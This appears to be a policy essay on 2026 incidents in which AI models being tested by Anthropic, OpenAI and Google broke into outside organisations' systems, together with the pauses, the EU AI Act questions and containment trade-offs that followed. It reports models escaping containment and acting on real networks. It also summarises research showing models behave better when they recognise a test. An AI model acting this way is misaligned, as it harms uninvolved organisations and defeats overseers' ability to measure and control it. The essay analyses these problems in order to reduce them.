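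OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found Claude's first three break-ins, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. The incidents involved live company data, malicious software that a model uploaded publicly and a compromised company network. Meta disclosed a similar case that summer. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

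Nobody has reported a physical injury from any of these accidents, but none of the affected organisations had agreed to take part in a test. The reports depend on developers looking for accidents and choosing to disclose them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but Anthropic's cases would probably have stayed unknown if the company had not gone back through its transcripts. At a public discussion of the failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and more visibility into internal deployments.

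Anthropic's search found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). That is roughly one in 47,000, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. Most of those runs presumably had no working internet connection, so the low rate mainly reflects how seldom a model had the opportunity. In the British institute's exercise, where testers had turned on internet access, the rate was about one run in five. The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that containment was preventing many more accidents.

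### What the pauses stopped

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations after finding the incidents, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026). OpenAI paused its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. An agent can act on other computers during this training, just as it can in a test.

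In the next, more extensive pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

| Limit in 2026 | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, 12 June | Public use of two models, and access for foreign staff | Tests by American staff and the government |
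| Anthropic's suspension, July | Cybersecurity evaluations | Public use and other tests |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning | Evaluation and public use |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Public use of released models |

An 11-day halt to evaluation probably does little harm if training stops too, because the model does not change in the meantime. If training continued, the developer would finish the pause with a more capable model and test results for an older version. If staff continued to use the model, its faults would affect real work while nobody was looking for them systematically. Anthropic's suspension had this drawback, because customers could still use its released models while the company had stopped its own tests of their hacking abilities. A short suspension may still be right if the test environment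 is unsafe.

Some useful work can continue even during a complete halt. Engineers can read the records of earlier runs, as Anthropic did, repair a faulty environment, and check it with ordinary software. But to find out whether the repaired environment will contain a capable model, they eventually have to run one inside it.

OpenAI now does this continually. Its strongest models test the containment, and frontier training runs without live internet access. If someone orders a halt, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds. The company has also introduced safety cases, similar in purpose to those California requires for autonomous vehicles. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review covers a stage that release bans do not, though OpenAI conducts it and can change the rules.

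### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When developers called for slower AI development in September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

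OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews account cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One topic was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

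On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

Whether the Commission can punish either company depends partly on the exemption for research and for testing before release. On a broad reading, the accidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. Some of the Commission's powers, such as ordering a company to withdraw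 a product, are hard to apply to unreleased models because they have no customers.

The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the models' risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this reading, a developer that let a model escape from a test may have failed to assess the risk properly, even though the test was lawful. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required on the RubyGems incident, so it apparently considers that an accident during testing can trigger a duty to report.

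Whether the exemption for testing before release applies may depend as much on the facts as on how the Act is read. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, it is unclear whether the exemption would cover that model, although it might still cover the unreleased one. A lawyer could also argue that the tests lost the exemption once they reached real systems, because the Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, though an accident hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing.

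Either reading could harm testing. Under the broad reading, developers would have less reason to report accidents in Europe. Under the narrow one, a company may search its records less thoroughly for fear of finding something that leads to a fine. The Commission could reduce this second risk by punishing poor containment and late reports more heavily than accidents that a company finds and discloses promptly.

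The June executive order told the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers, but hacking offences generally require intent, and the testing incidents were accidents. Gori notes that under the EU's product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that it did not willingly let a product leave its control. A court would then have to decide how much the developer needed to have done to prevent that.

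### Banning dangerous tests or containing them

Hugging Face could reasonably object to bearing the risk of OpenAI's experiments, but there are ways to protect outsiders besides banning testing.

Let c be the chance that containment fails during a run, and m the chance that the model then harms someone outside. The expected number of accidents in n runs is

n × c × m.

Suppose m is 0.2, close to the share in the British exercise, and c, the chance that containment fails, is 1 in 10,000. A million test runs would then cause about 20 accidents. If containment failed only once in a million runs, the expected number would fall to 0.2. A ban on testing would reduce it to zero, but nobody would then learn the value of m. That value matters more after release, because customers often give agents an open internet connection, which makes c equal to 1. Safeguards should make m much lower in a released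 model, but the developer can confirm this only by testing.

The calculation favours a duty to contain tests over a ban, but it assumes that c depends only on the test environment, though a more capable model may be better at escaping. Anthropic's models found a connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so checking the settings would not have been enough to prevent the escape. And if one escape could be catastrophic, even 0.2 expected accidents would be far too many.

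Regulators could respond with something like the FDA's partial clinical hold, letting most tests continue but forbidding a particular one, such as a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards, until the developer showed that its containment would work. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that the required measures could include restricting internet access until a company corrects its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, likewise preferred clearer rules and deterrent fines to a ban on research. Outsiders would need to inspect the containment, since OpenAI missed warning signs in its own records and Anthropic did not notice its accidents when they happened.

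### Models that recognise a test

Better containment can make a test less informative. A sealed environment with invented companies and no real internet may look artificial, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it would in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's skill at spotting tests, but that skill alone does not prove that a model changes its behaviour.

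Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) looked for that change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They gave models chances to act covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from the user. Anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

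Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports a similar finding from a different method. Researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising artificial scenarios, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. These experiments used models that have since been replaced by more capable ones. They are still good evidence that awareness of a test can affect the result, but they cannot show how large the effect is in current models.

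The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% when it does not. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate will be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If the model mistakes 5% of real use for a test, its rate after release will be about 9.6%, five times the 1.9% measured in testing. More tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate after release.

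A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. Google's description suggests that Gemini treated the three companies' accounts as part of its exercise. An agent that makes this mistake may do damage that it would avoid if it recognised the systems as real. Developers therefore need to test whether agents stop when they reach something outside the exercise, and they can do this safely with replicas of outside systems.

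Monitored use by a developer's own staff is less artificial than a test because the tasks are real. It can reveal faults that a model does not show in a recognisable test, but the model may already have access to the company's code and credentials. OpenAI's review before staff use and California's duty to assess internal risks both apply at this stage, when the model's mistakes can affect other people even though the public cannot yet use it.
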